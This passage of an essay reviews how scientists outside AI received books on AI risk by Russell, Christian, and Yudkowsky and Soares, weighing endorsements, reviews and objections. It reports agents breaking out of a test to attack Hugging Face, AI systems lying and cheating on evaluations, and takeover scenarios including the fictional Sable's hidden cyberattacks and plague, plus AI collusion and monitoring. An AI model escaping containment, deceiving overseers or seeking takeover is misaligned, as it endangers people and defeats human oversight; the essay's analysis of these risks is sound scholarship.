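4. Its common sense and values would therefore restrain the way it pursued its goals.

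Mitchell admits that she can't prove this. She also doubts that a machine could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Our brain cells calculate rapidly, but we can't use that speed to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell thinks an intelligent machine might likewise be unable to use its own circuits for fast arithmetic. But even if she is right, the machine could run an ordinary calculator program and get the answer almost instantly.

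Russell had already answered the main objection when replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society must understand that it is causing problems for people. Russell agrees that it might understand this, but if its objective leaves out what those people care about, it has no reason to avoid causing them problems. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's wishes better than most friends do and use that understanding to steal from the victim.

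Mitchell and Russell debated the question on a Munk Debates podcast in 2021. According to a forum post, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense, so it would be wrong to call it superintelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system could have harmful goals as easily as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good". The post suggests that they were using "intelligent" in different senses, with Russell meaning the ability to influence the future in pursuit of many different goals and Mitchell meaning something closer to being helpful and friendly.

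That doesn't fully answer Mitchell, because she was also predicting what engineers can build. Russell assumes they could give a highly capable machine almost any objective, as they do with systems that learn from rewards. Mitchell thinks no machine could become that capable without acquiring human values. A commenter on the post suggested a middle position, in which a capable machine might understand what we mean by an instruction but never use that understanding to correct its own goals. Similarly, people can realise that their parents hoped they would want something different and still want what they already want.

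Later systems give each side some support. Chatbots learn from human writing and often work out what people mean by a badly worded request, which is closer to what Mitchell expected than to Russell's literal-minded machines. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to break out of their test, and whatever common sense they had did not stop them. Mitchell also wrote that machines were far below human level in all but narrow tasks, and that general intelligence would take "many decades, if not centuries". A general-purpose model can now solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, so her description is out of date, though her forecast about general intelligence could still be right.

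Mitchell still disagreed with Russell after ChatGPT was released. In June 2023 she argued before an audience in Toronto that AI research was not an existential threat. The AI researcher Yann LeCun joined her in arguing against Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

### Does superintelligence deserve so much attention?

Some reviewers accepted that superintelligence was worth studying but thought other problems were more urgent. One was Kanta Dihal, who leads a Cambridge project on stories about AI and is therefore a borderline example of a scientist outside AI. In her Physics Today review, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) praised Russell's clear explanations and his jokes. She mainly objected that too many people write about superintelligence when existing software already causes injustice. She thought superintelligence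 was a much smaller risk to the next generation than global warming or a world war. Russell quotes Alexander's remark that "a couple of bright people" should start work on the problem, and Dihal replied that the emphasis should be on how few people that is.

Dihal also found Russell's idea of a beneficial machine confusing. Russell says that machines are beneficial if we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives, a definition she thought made more sense for computer programs than for human behaviour. She wanted to read more about what AI already does well, such as improving weather forecasts. Mitchell's priorities in the 2021 debate were similar to Dihal's. The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing body on whose council Mitchell sat, reported that she named surveillance, racial and gender bias, and untrustworthy systems.

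Russell answers that when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't settle how to divide researchers between superintelligence and biased software. Dihal's argument doesn't settle that either, because she doesn't put numbers on the risks she compares.

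John Gilbey, another borderline case because he teaches in the computer science department at Aberystwyth University, had fewer reservations when he reviewed the book for Times Higher Education. He thought Russell had found a "well-argued middle ground" between giving up AI and letting it develop unchecked. He was struck by Russell's warning that people might come to depend so heavily on machines that they could no longer manage them, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Russell thinks the remedy would have to be cultural, because better engineering could make people even more dependent.

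The problem of optimising an incomplete objective, which is central to *Human Compatible*, also exists outside computing. A recommendation of Russell's book on the website Five Books compares the problem to setting targets for public services. If a hospital has to admit patients within a certain time, its managers may meet the target by leaving patients waiting somewhere else. Social scientists who study such targets have already seen problems of this kind.

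The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that Russell's warning was unnecessary because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with the serious risks of AI. Russell replied that the same culture had produced the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that it works only when people point out what could go wrong. He added that accidents can also deprive society of a technology's benefits. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. Pinker and Russell later discussed the risks of superintelligence on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute.

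The search covered newspapers, general science magazines, blogs and podcasts. It did not cover specialist journals in economics, psychology, medicine or mathematics, which may have reviewed the book.

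## Did The Alignment Problem persuade scientists who doubted the catastrophic case?

Bostrom and Russell both asked readers to think about machines that nobody had built. Some scientists found this unconvincing, and Dihal thought the injustice caused by existing software was more urgent. Christian starts with that software, so his book had a better chance than Bostrom's or Russell's of persuading any doubters who were waiting for evidence from real systems.

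The search found no scientist outside AI who says *The Alignment Problem* made them take catastrophic risk seriously, though doctors and other scientists read the book and liked it.

### What did scientists and doctors praise?

David Shaywitz, a physician-scientist who taught biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, reviewed the book for The Wall Street Journal within three weeks of publication. In *‘The Alignment Problem’ Review* (Shaywitz, 2020), he called it "nuanced and captivating". He began with the book's pneumonia patients, then turned to a case about language.

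Researchers had fed a program a vast amount of text, and it learned to represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways got similar lists, so the researchers could do arithmetic with them. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "queen". But "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "nurse", and the same sum starting from "shopkeeper" gave "housewife". The program had picked up the sexism in the text along with the meanings of the words.

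Shaywitz also enjoyed the chapters on how machines learn. A program that learns by trial and error can quickly master Space Invaders, where almost any shooting earns points, but it struggles with Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to swing across a pit and climb a ladder before scoring. Programs did better at Montezuma's Revenge once researchers also rewarded them for curiosity. A program that learns by imitation might copy a skilled driver who can safely take a road along a cliff. The program might be wiser to go inland, but it can't learn that from a driver who never needs to.

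The most forward-looking part of the review is about machines that infer our values from our behaviour. Shaywitz repeats Christian's worry that they might learn what we are like now, perhaps from our browser histories, and miss what we would like to become. He doesn't mention extinction or a loss of human control.

The search found one review of *The Alignment Problem* in a medical journal, written by the psychiatrist Declan Grabb (2024) for the Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law. Grabb thought Christian had done "an exceptional job" of summarising the history of AI and researchers' attempts to align it. He discussed all nine chapters without singling one out, then considered what they mean for forensic psychiatrists, who work on legal matters involving mental illness.

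Grabb draws most on the chapters on fairness and transparency. Courts have used programs to help decide who gets parole, and Christian shows that these can repeat old biases while looking objective. Grabb expects similar programs to recommend drugs, or to advise a hospital to admit someone against their will to prevent a suicide. He asks how much of a program's reasoning doctors should be able to see before they trust it, and what should happen when its advice does harm.

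He comes closest to the other three books when he discusses AI agents. He wants people to support systems that value human life, and asks how an agent would deal with a user who was thinking about suicide or murder. But he is concerned with danger to individual patients and the people around them, and doesn't mention extinction. He was writing 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and begins by remarking how suddenly everyone had started talking about AI. Even if he had said that his views had changed, ChatGPT would have been an obvious alternative explanation to the book.

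Christian's website quotes praise from other scientists. The mathematician Hannah Fry called the book "superb", and Nature called it "meticulously researched and superbly written". Cathy O'Neil, a borderline case because she is a mathematician who now works mainly as a writer, praised its account of the researchers who study whether algorithms are fair. Martin Rees was grateful for a "balanced and hype-free perspective", but he didn't suggest that the book might make sceptics think again, as he had in his comment on *Superintelligence*.

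Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also endorsed the book. Nadella's company was investing heavily in AI, and Tallinn has spent years warning that AI could end humanity. Since both recommended the book, we can infer little about readers' views on catastrophic risk from their praise for it.

No reviews of *The Alignment Problem* turned up in a brief search of psychology, neuroscience and statistics journals, though there may be some. Psychologists would be natural reviewers, since the middle of the book is partly a history of their field, including B. F. Skinner's work on training animals with rewards.

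### The National Academies award

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, gave Christian one of their first Eric and Wendy Schmidt Awards for Excellence in Science Communications. The National Academies (2022) announced 24 awards in six categories. Christian's was one of three $20,000 awards for freelance journalists. Ben Rawlence won the $40,000 top prize in that category for *The Treeline*, a book about northern forests and climate change.

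Leah Jamieson, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Purdue University, chaired the selection committee, which chose from 550 entries. The committee and jury had 27 members, according to Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation that funded the awards. Schmidt Sciences' *Science Communications* describes the judges as leading scientists and experts in science communication and journalism.

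The awards were for work that appeared between January 2021 and February 2022, but the hardback of *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020. The National Academies listed the winning entry as the Norton paperback, which presumably made the book eligible.

The Academies published the judges' comments on the six top-prize winners but not on the other 18, so we don't know what the judges admired in Christian's book. The awards recognise creative work that explains science to the public. A judge could think Christian explained machine learning very well without fearing superintelligence, and the announcement includes no account of a judge changing their mind.

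### Did the book change anyone's mind?

The search found no scientist outside AI who credits Christian's book with persuading them to take catastrophe seriously. Grabb clearly takes bias and badly chosen rewards seriously, but he doesn't say that he ever thought otherwise.

The best example of a doubter whom Christian won over is an anonymous reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, the reviewer objects to the usual argument about superintelligence because it assumes that such a machine would be a "world optimizer", one that would try to rearrange the whole world to suit its goal. The reviewer suggests that a world optimizer might be hard to build even if superintelligence is easy to build.

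The reviewer expected Christian to offer "vague abstract arguments untethered from technical reality" and searched the book for mistakes. But whenever Christian seemed to have missed something, he dealt with it a few pages later. When he discussed managing people through rewards, for instance, he seemed to forget that managers also lead by example, but a whole chapter on imitation followed. The reviewer conceded "through gritted teeth" that the book was "a fantastic book in all respects".

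The reviewer did change their mind, but the belief they admit was wrong was about the book. Christian's cases don't remove the doubt about world optimizers. The motorboat that circled the lagoon was pursuing the wrong goal, but that goal didn't involve changing anything outside the game. We also don't know whether the reviewer is a scientist.

Another reader changed their mind about how to present the argument. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor (2021) already feared that AI could become clever enough to subjugate people. They were at first sceptical of Christian's focus on existing systems because, in their view, most writers who choose that focus overlook the scale of the danger. They came to think that Christian encourages readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are "the tip of an iceberg", but still found it hard to tell how serious Christian thought the threat was.

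*A functional contextual, observer-centric, quantum mechanical, and neuro-symbolic approach*, a paper that draws on psychology and neuroscience, uses the three-part division from Christian's *The Alignment Problem* to explain alignment and mentions "potentially existential risks". That shows his way of organising the subject has spread to other fields, but people often cite a book because it conveniently summarises what they already believe.

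The search covered reviews, publicity, award announcements, and some blogs, forums and academic papers, but it did not thoroughly cover interviews and podcasts. It found no scientists who credited the book with changing their minds, but because of that gap, this is weaker evidence that there were none than the same result was for *Superintelligence*.

### Who recommends it to newcomers?

People who work on AI safety often recommend Christian's book to beginners. In a 2021 forum comment, one person who had read only part of *The Alignment Problem* and *Human Compatible* said they had talked to about five AI safety researchers, almost all of whom recommended *The Alignment Problem* over the other book.

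This advice comes from researchers in the field who already believed that the subject mattered, and they may have preferred Christian because he describes their work accurately. Five people are also too few to represent the field, and the comment includes no example of a newcomer who followed the advice.

80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on problems such as AI risk, also admired the book. In the introduction to its March 2021 podcast interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the charity called the book "an insightful and comprehensive review" of research on the subject. Because 80,000 Hours wants to recruit researchers, it has good reason to like a book that shows them what they could work on.

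A more informative recommendation came from a forum user who wasn't an AI researcher and had read all three books then available. Another user had asked for a single book that set out every step of the case for danger and included everyday examples. The first user recommended *The Alignment Problem* because it was much easier to digest, which mattered more to them than its being less rigorous. *Human Compatible* and *Superintelligence* seemed to them better suited to people who already knew something about AI safety. But *The Alignment Problem* meets only the request for examples, because Christian doesn't set out the steps that lead from them to catastrophe.

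### Do real cases persuade better than imagined ones?

The argument for starting with present failures is that readers can check them. T. D. Wilson thought Bostrom's assumptions lacked evidence, but that objection doesn't apply to the pneumonia records. The Alignment Forum reviewer set out to find errors but was impressed because the ideas had "passed practical empirical tests". Scientists who respect the evidence in the early chapters may also be more willing to listen when Christian reports that some researchers fear something worse.

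To get from Christian's cases to catastrophe, a reader has to accept something like this:

1. Existing systems often pursue something other than what their makers intended.
2. The makers often fail to see this in advance.
3. Such faults will not disappear as systems become more capable.
4. A much more capable system could do enormous damage before anyone corrected it.
5. That damage could include human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

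Christian's cases are good evidence for the first two steps. They give some support to the third, because larger neural networks, like Caruana's, are hard to inspect. They give little support to the fourth, because people caught the asthma rule in time. A doctor could reasonably conclude from these cases that hospitals should test their software carefully. To expect catastrophe, the doctor would also need a reason to think testing will stop working, such as Bostrom's argument that a capable machine might behave well until it no longer has to.

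Shaywitz's review is a small example of a reader stopping at this point. He defines the alignment problem with a phrase from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who distinguished "the purpose put into the machine" from the purpose people really desire. The phrase comes from a 1960 article in which Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people can't intervene in time. Shaywitz keeps the part about the wrong purpose, which fits the hospital software, but omits the part about being unable to stop the machine.

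People can even treat AI's present failures as a reason not to worry about future ones, as Dihal did. Melanie Mitchell also worries about bias and untrustworthy systems, but she has argued that AI research is not an existential threat. Both could accept everything Christian reports about face recognition and parole without changing their positions.

Readers who already know the larger argument find it easier to see in the book. According to the Alignment Forum's extended summary, published at the same time as the book, the connections to it "aren't always explicit", but "a knowledgeable reader" can make them. Such a reader would recognise the motorboat as an example of a general problem that could become much more dangerous in a stronger system, while a newcomer might just find it funny.

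The word "alignment" has also changed in meaning, which makes it easier to accept the cases alone. A scientist can now say alignment matters and mean only that chatbots should be more accurate. *Desired behaviors* (2025), a paper on the ethics of machine learning, traces the word from a 2017 set of principles about "highly autonomous AI systems" to recent work on chatbots. In 2022, for example, researchers at OpenAI were concerned with language models that made up facts, wrote biased or toxic text, or ignored instructions.

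Other readers applied the book to their own concerns, much as Grabb did. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a review written for military lawyers, uses the book to discuss who would be responsible when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake, although Christian mentions "killer robots" only briefly. A review from Hofstra University, *Artificial Intelligence: Harrowing or Hopeful Job Futures?*, connects the book to employment. Concrete cases seem to help people see what AI could do wrong in work they know well.

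I think the reception is weak evidence that readers accept the cases and leave the larger conclusion aside. Reviews in psychiatry journals focus on psychiatry, and newspaper reviews are short, so Grabb and Shaywitz may have had opinions about extinction that they left out. The reviews also can't show which approach persuades better, because nobody gave similar readers different books and compared their opinions afterwards.

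Christian told Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that he wanted the book to give judges, doctors and policymakers "a kind of machine-learning 101", since many of them suddenly had to use AI without training in it. This was a more modest aim than converting sceptics. He also said that the methods developers use to align chatbots, including learning from human judgements, had worked better than he would have imagined a couple of years earlier, but that nobody knew how well they would work on more capable systems.

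## How did scientists in other fields receive If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies?

Scientists outside AI were more sharply divided over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than over the earlier books. A leading geneticist and a Nobel-winning economist endorsed it, and two family doctors wrote sympathetic reviews for their colleagues. Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, thought Yudkowsky and Soares were simply wrong. Several reviewers took the danger seriously but thought the authors claimed more certainty than they could justify.

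### Who endorsed the book?

The page *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the authors' website lists 23 endorsements. Eight appear under "Science and Academia", but two of those are from people who work on AI. Bart Selman helped organise the 2009 Asilomar meeting, and Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. The table covers the other six and one from Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert whom the site groups with actors and writers.

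| Name | Field | Earlier interest in AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| George Church | Genetics | Adviser to the Future of Life Institute |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | Not known |
| Dorothy Sue Cobble | Labour studies | Not known |
| Max Tegmark | Physics (borderline, because of his advocacy) | Public warnings since 2014 |
| Scott Aaronson | Theoretical computer science (borderline) | Safety research at OpenAI |
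| Bruce Schneier | Computer security (borderline) | Signed the May 2023 statement on extinction |
| Huw Price | Philosophy (borderline) | Co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |

Five of the seven endorsers already had some connection with the subject. We can't tell from Church's advisory role how worried he already was, so the book may have made him more worried. Bernanke and Cobble are the most likely to have been new to the argument, but neither describes what they thought before reading it.

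Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, words his endorsement carefully, recommending the book as a clear and compelling account of the risks that advanced AI "could pose" to humanity. He doesn't say he expects everyone to die, or that he wants governments to halt AI development. Cobble is more vehement, writing of the "insanity and hubris" of trying to build thinking machines that could kill us all.

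Church goes furthest of the three. He takes the danger for granted, saying the book shows how we "can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing us all". He particularly liked its story of an inventor who was responsible for both leaded petrol and Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. To Church, the story explains why top thinkers so often fail to see the catastrophes they create. A geneticist is well placed to judge that point about scientists and their inventions, but we can't infer from it what he thinks of the book's claims about how AI systems acquire goals.

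Some people endorsed the book without accepting its conclusion. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the American military's Joint AI Center, says he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction, though he allows that this may be "a failure of imagination on my part". Aaronson's endorsement comes from a post on his blog, in which he says he would like everyone who cares about the future to read the book, "regardless of how much they agree or disagree". The praise page leaves out those quoted words, so a visitor could easily think he agrees with the book more than he does.

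### What did reviewers in other fields think?

The most sympathetic independent reviews came from medicine. Huntington (2026), a physician at the Center for Family Medicine in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, reviewed the book in *Family Medicine* in July. He uses DNA to explain the book's claim that engineers grow AI systems. Biologists can read the human genome, but they can't tell from it why one person is a psychopath and another a saint. Likewise, engineers can see every number in an AI system without knowing what the numbers mean.

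Huntington calls human annihilation "the pinnacle of poor health" and puts superintelligence alongside climate change and nuclear war as a threat relevant to family doctors and their patients. He found the book's tone cautious, not shrill. Much of the review is summary, which often makes it hard to tell his opinions from Yudkowsky and Soares's, but he raises no objection to their main argument. He does notice a tension between their closing demand for a complete prohibition and their earlier suggestion that people could, with enough care, make a superintelligence that keeps a sense of wonder. They doubt that humanity has the will to do the work. Huntington doesn't say what he thought about AI before he read the book.

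Lawson (2025), who edits the British Journal of General Practice, reviewed the book on the journal's website, BJGP Life, on 18 October 2025. He admitted that the message sounded melodramatic but found the authors "grimly persuasive". He seems to have been most impressed by the point that people would have to solve the alignment problem at the first attempt. He thought this much harder than building a nuclear weapon, because nuclear weapons are not cleverer than their makers and cannot copy or improve themselves. He wanted his readers to press policymakers to act, though he saw no need to stop using existing AI.

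Lawson also relied on Geoffrey Hinton's reputation to show that Yudkowsky and Soares were not "a couple of cranks". He noted that Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI and put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. That is far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, so a reader who accepts Hinton's estimate has accepted a weaker claim than the one in the book's title.

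Two readers commented below the review. David Misselbrook recommended a longer essay on AI in the London Review of Books. Dave Mummery said there was nothing new here, because John Searle's Chinese room had already shown that computers understand nothing. Searle had used the argument to dismiss the danger of a machine uprising, but Mummery drew an alarming conclusion from it, asking why we are letting AI run our lives and direct health policy if it understands nothing. Lawson replied that people use the term "AI" for everything from a glorified spellchecker to a machine that could kill us all, which makes it hard to discuss either.

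Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas at Austin, said they were not experts on superintelligence and would not judge whether it would end humanity, since highly qualified people disagreed. They found the book's parables plausible on the surface but difficult to assess. They agreed with the chapter on why people play down catastrophes, and recognised several known biases in the AI industry. People find it hard to see a danger when their income depends on ignoring it, they overestimate the chance of a good result, and they respond more to a rival company's progress than to a disaster they can barely picture. The reviewers added the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with a project because one has already spent so much on it.

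This is probably the best example of scholars reviewing only what they knew about. The biases explain why people might underestimate a danger, but they don't show how large it is, since someone could be just as biased about a risk that turned out to be small.

Becker's review for The Atlantic was the most hostile by anyone with scientific training, though he is a borderline case because he now works as a writer. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, he found it rambling, condescending and shallow. He accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but wrote that they "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". He had made up his mind about Yudkowsky before this book appeared. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a June review of Becker's own book, *More Everything Forever*, notes that Becker's book opens with Yudkowsky's ideas.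 The subtitle of Becker's book refers to a Silicon Valley "crusade to control the fate of humanity".

Becker discussed his review with Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf says he expected to hate the book and did. Neither man was likely to be persuaded, so we can infer little from their hostility about how an undecided scientist would respond. We have to judge their arguments separately from their tone.

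Aaronson (2025), who works mainly on the theory of quantum computing, was much more sympathetic but still disagreed with a good deal. He read a draft and offered some "preliminary thoughts" before publication. In 2008 he had agreed with most of his computer science colleagues that Yudkowsky's worries were comically premature. He changed his mind largely because AI systems became far more capable than he expected, and some began lying to people in pursuit of a goal or cheating on the measures used to evaluate them. He also gives some credit to "superb writing like Eliezer's and Nate's".

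Aaronson thinks that even readers who accept only a quarter of the book will probably finish it convinced, as he is, that governments should be more cautious about AI. But he is much less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares that catastrophe will follow. He doubts, for instance, that the orthogonality thesis (that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities) holds in the way that would matter in practice, and he arranged to debate it with Soares at a conference in Berkeley. Aaronson (2026) later announced that he would host Soares at the University of Texas at Austin that February for a talk and questions about the book.

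The search found no review in Nature or Science. It did not go through Science separately, or through specialist journals in physics, biology and economics, so it could have missed some. The only science magazine review that Wikipedia lists is by Jacob Aron of New Scientist, who called the book "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed".

### Is the title too certain?

Reviewers of many kinds thought Yudkowsky and Soares were too sure of themselves. One was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is only partly an outsider to AI because he has also founded AI companies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, which introduced his review for The Times Literary Supplement, Marcus wrote, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He placed the truth between Tegmark's claim that the book was the most important of the decade and a New York Times reviewer's comparison of it to a Scientology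 manual. In the review itself, as quoted by Wikipedia, Marcus wrote that things are worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

The most detailed version of this objection comes from a journalist. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, argues that the book leaves the following open:

1. How hard is alignment?
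2. Would a misaligned AI succeed in overthrowing humanity?
3. What will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI?

The book's conclusion depends on a bad answer to all three questions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that alignment fails, a 90 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would then win, and a 90 per cent chance that nothing people do beforehand will prevent this. The chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. To reach that figure with three equal chances, each would have to be more than 99.8 per cent.

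Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this objection makes catastrophe look easier to prevent than it is. They present their story of extinction as one of countless possible routes, and blocking one may do little good if a superintelligence can find another. They would also say that a 73 per cent risk, or even a 7 per cent risk, is intolerable. Kraus partly agrees, since he says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. The objection therefore seriously weakens the title's claim but is much less of a problem for the book's demand for drastic precautions.

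On the first question, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to three difficult kinds of engineering. Engineers often discover a fault in a space probe only after launch, when they can't reach it. A nuclear reaction can speed up faster than its operators can respond. A computer security system has to withstand an intelligent opponent looking for a weakness. They think alignment combines all these problems, with the AI itself as the opponent.

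Kraus doubts that comparisons can establish so much. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but they respond by listing ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus points out that this is just another comparison, and that one could as easily say that nuclear weapons were developed from explosives, while superintelligence would be developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also objects to comparing AI training to evolution, because engineers can check and correct an AI as they train it, and their companies have to sell useful products and obey the law.

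Kraus thinks the best reason for hope is that people could use AI to work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. This seems too strong, because a weaker AI might still produce many useful results that people could check, even if no one could check a complete solution. Kraus admits that existing chatbots may be too unreliable for this, but sees no reason to rule it out for their successors.

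Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that tests on weak systems may not apply to strong ones. A spacecraft that works on Earth may fail near Mars, and an alignment method that works on an AI too weak to kill anyone may fail on the first one strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus asks why there should be a sharp break between weak and strong systems. If ability rises gradually, engineers could learn from each generation before building the next. This is partly the old disagreement between Bostrom and Hanson over how suddenly machines will improve, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't be nearly certain of their conclusion unless they settle it.

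Kraus's third question concerns the book's fictional AI, Sable. Its developer does little testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Sable then starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus thinks people would become alarmed and respond long before that point. The authors expect some alarm but say that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks.

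Events in 2026 partly support Kraus. OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents within days, so people did not blame human hackers for long. Politicians and major news organisations reacted with alarm when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a warning about extinction, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. But the agents in July were not superintelligent and did not need to hide for years. Public alarm also does not guarantee effective control, so the book could still be right that the response will be too weak.

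People have often predicted disasters that never came, which is another reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares. They fill a chapter with dangers that experts ignored, including leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) counters with Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outrun the food supply, and with widespread fears that the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, would cause chaos in 2000. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010.

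Failed predictions are a good reason to trust someone's confidence less, but they don't show that the person's next prediction is false. Shariatmadari says that someone can be overconfident and a serial prophet of doom "and still be right". He also warns that we all want the book to be wrong and so may accept objections to it too easily. Lists of past disasters can't settle the question for either side, because anyone can choose the examples that suit them.

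### How does the argument get from intelligence to extinction?

Several reviewers thought the book left out a step between a very capable machine and the death of everyone on Earth, but they disagreed about where the gap was. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier complains more generally that the authors don't fully explain some of their premises.

A journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, and agrees with about half of what he thinks, reviewed the book for The Argument. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book assumes without much argument that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. Many people who aren't afraid of AI imagine a much better version of ChatGPT, which would answer questions brilliantly and have no further goals, rather than a hostile machine they would outwit. If engineers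 can build that better ChatGPT, people could have the benefits of superintelligence without the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely here on the second step of their argument, that training for success produces something like wanting. A chess program that reliably protects its queen behaves as if it wanted to win, whatever it feels. A system that conducts long research projects will also have to keep pursuing an aim when it meets obstacles. The reviewer concedes that companies have already built AI agents and that businesses want to hire "AI employees". So even if a harmless question-answering superintelligence is possible, companies have a commercial reason to build agents instead. But the argument for extinction requires an AI with a plan for the whole future, and a system that wants to finish a task doesn't obviously have one.

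Others accept that a machine might pursue a harmful goal but doubt that it could achieve it. Aaronson reacted this way when the AI in the story invents tiny machines that copy themselves and consume the surface of the Earth within days. Part of him, he wrote, "still screams out that there must be practical bottlenecks". Evgenii, a commenter on his blog, wrote that every such scenario comes down to "AI is indistinguishable from magic, we die".

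One reason for this doubt comes from biology. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a virus is like building a Lego model without instructions. A scientist needs the right parts in the right order, at the right temperature, and the model may collapse if one part is out of place. If knowing the parts were enough, he said, designing drugs would be easy. Xing was discussing the danger of engineered plagues in general, not reviewing the book. Church, a geneticist, endorsed the book, which includes a scenario in which an AI releases a deadly virus. People with training in biology therefore disagree about the risk, though Church did not say in his endorsement whether he finds that scenario realistic.

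Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data than we do, simulate many experiments, and use its first real experiments to build faster laboratories. Soares told Scripps News that such a system might make new life forms in an automated laboratory without human help. He and Yudkowsky also deny that an AI would be trapped inside a computer any more than people are trapped in their brains. These replies make a rapid takeover conceivable, but they don't establish how much time the experiments would save, and some biological processes can't be sped up.

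The book's main reply is that we should not expect to know how a superintelligence would defeat us. A good chess player can be sure she will lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, without predicting any of its moves. A cavalry regiment from 1825 could not have guessed how a modern army would destroy it. The reviewer for The Argument finds this part of the book convincing, and illustrates it with a child who leaves superglue on the floor and is astonished when a parent works out what happened. Small children can't outwit adults because they don't know which clues will give them away, and the reviewer thinks human plans to imprison a superintelligence would fail for the same reason.

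Chess has fixed rules, however, and both players start with equal forces. Kraus notes that an AI would face billions of people who control the laboratories and power stations, and perhaps billions of other AI systems. Companies could better secure the files that make up an AI, biological laboratories could better secure their equipment, and cheaper AI systems could monitor the more powerful ones for signs of plotting. The authors expect the AI systems to cooperate against us, since we wouldn't know how to keep any of them on our side. Kraus replies that preventing that much collusion may not require perfect alignment.

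Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show them to be wrong. If the authors decline to say how or when extinction will happen, it is hard to see what could prove them wrong before it happens. But the claims leading up to their conclusion are easier to test. If researchers could reliably give AI systems the goals they intended and show that the systems kept those goals in new situations, that would be strong evidence against the book's third step.

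Karpf thinks the gap opens at the start, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't properly define intelligence. He compares them to people who build "intellectual sandcastles" and think they have poured concrete. They describe intelligence as skill at predicting events and steering them towards an outcome, and argue that engineers can grow it without understanding it. This description may be too vague for a psychologist who wants to measure intelligence, but it is clear enough to explain why a machine that far exceeded us at both skills would be dangerous. However, if steering includes the power to change the physical world, then the definition assumes that a very intelligent machine would have that power, which critics like Xing doubt.

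### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics from the humanities and social sciences, and some science writers, objected instead that books like this one help the AI industry or draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Becker wrote in The Atlantic that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy us "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve all our problems. Both groups treat it as immensely powerful, which is what companies want investors to believe.

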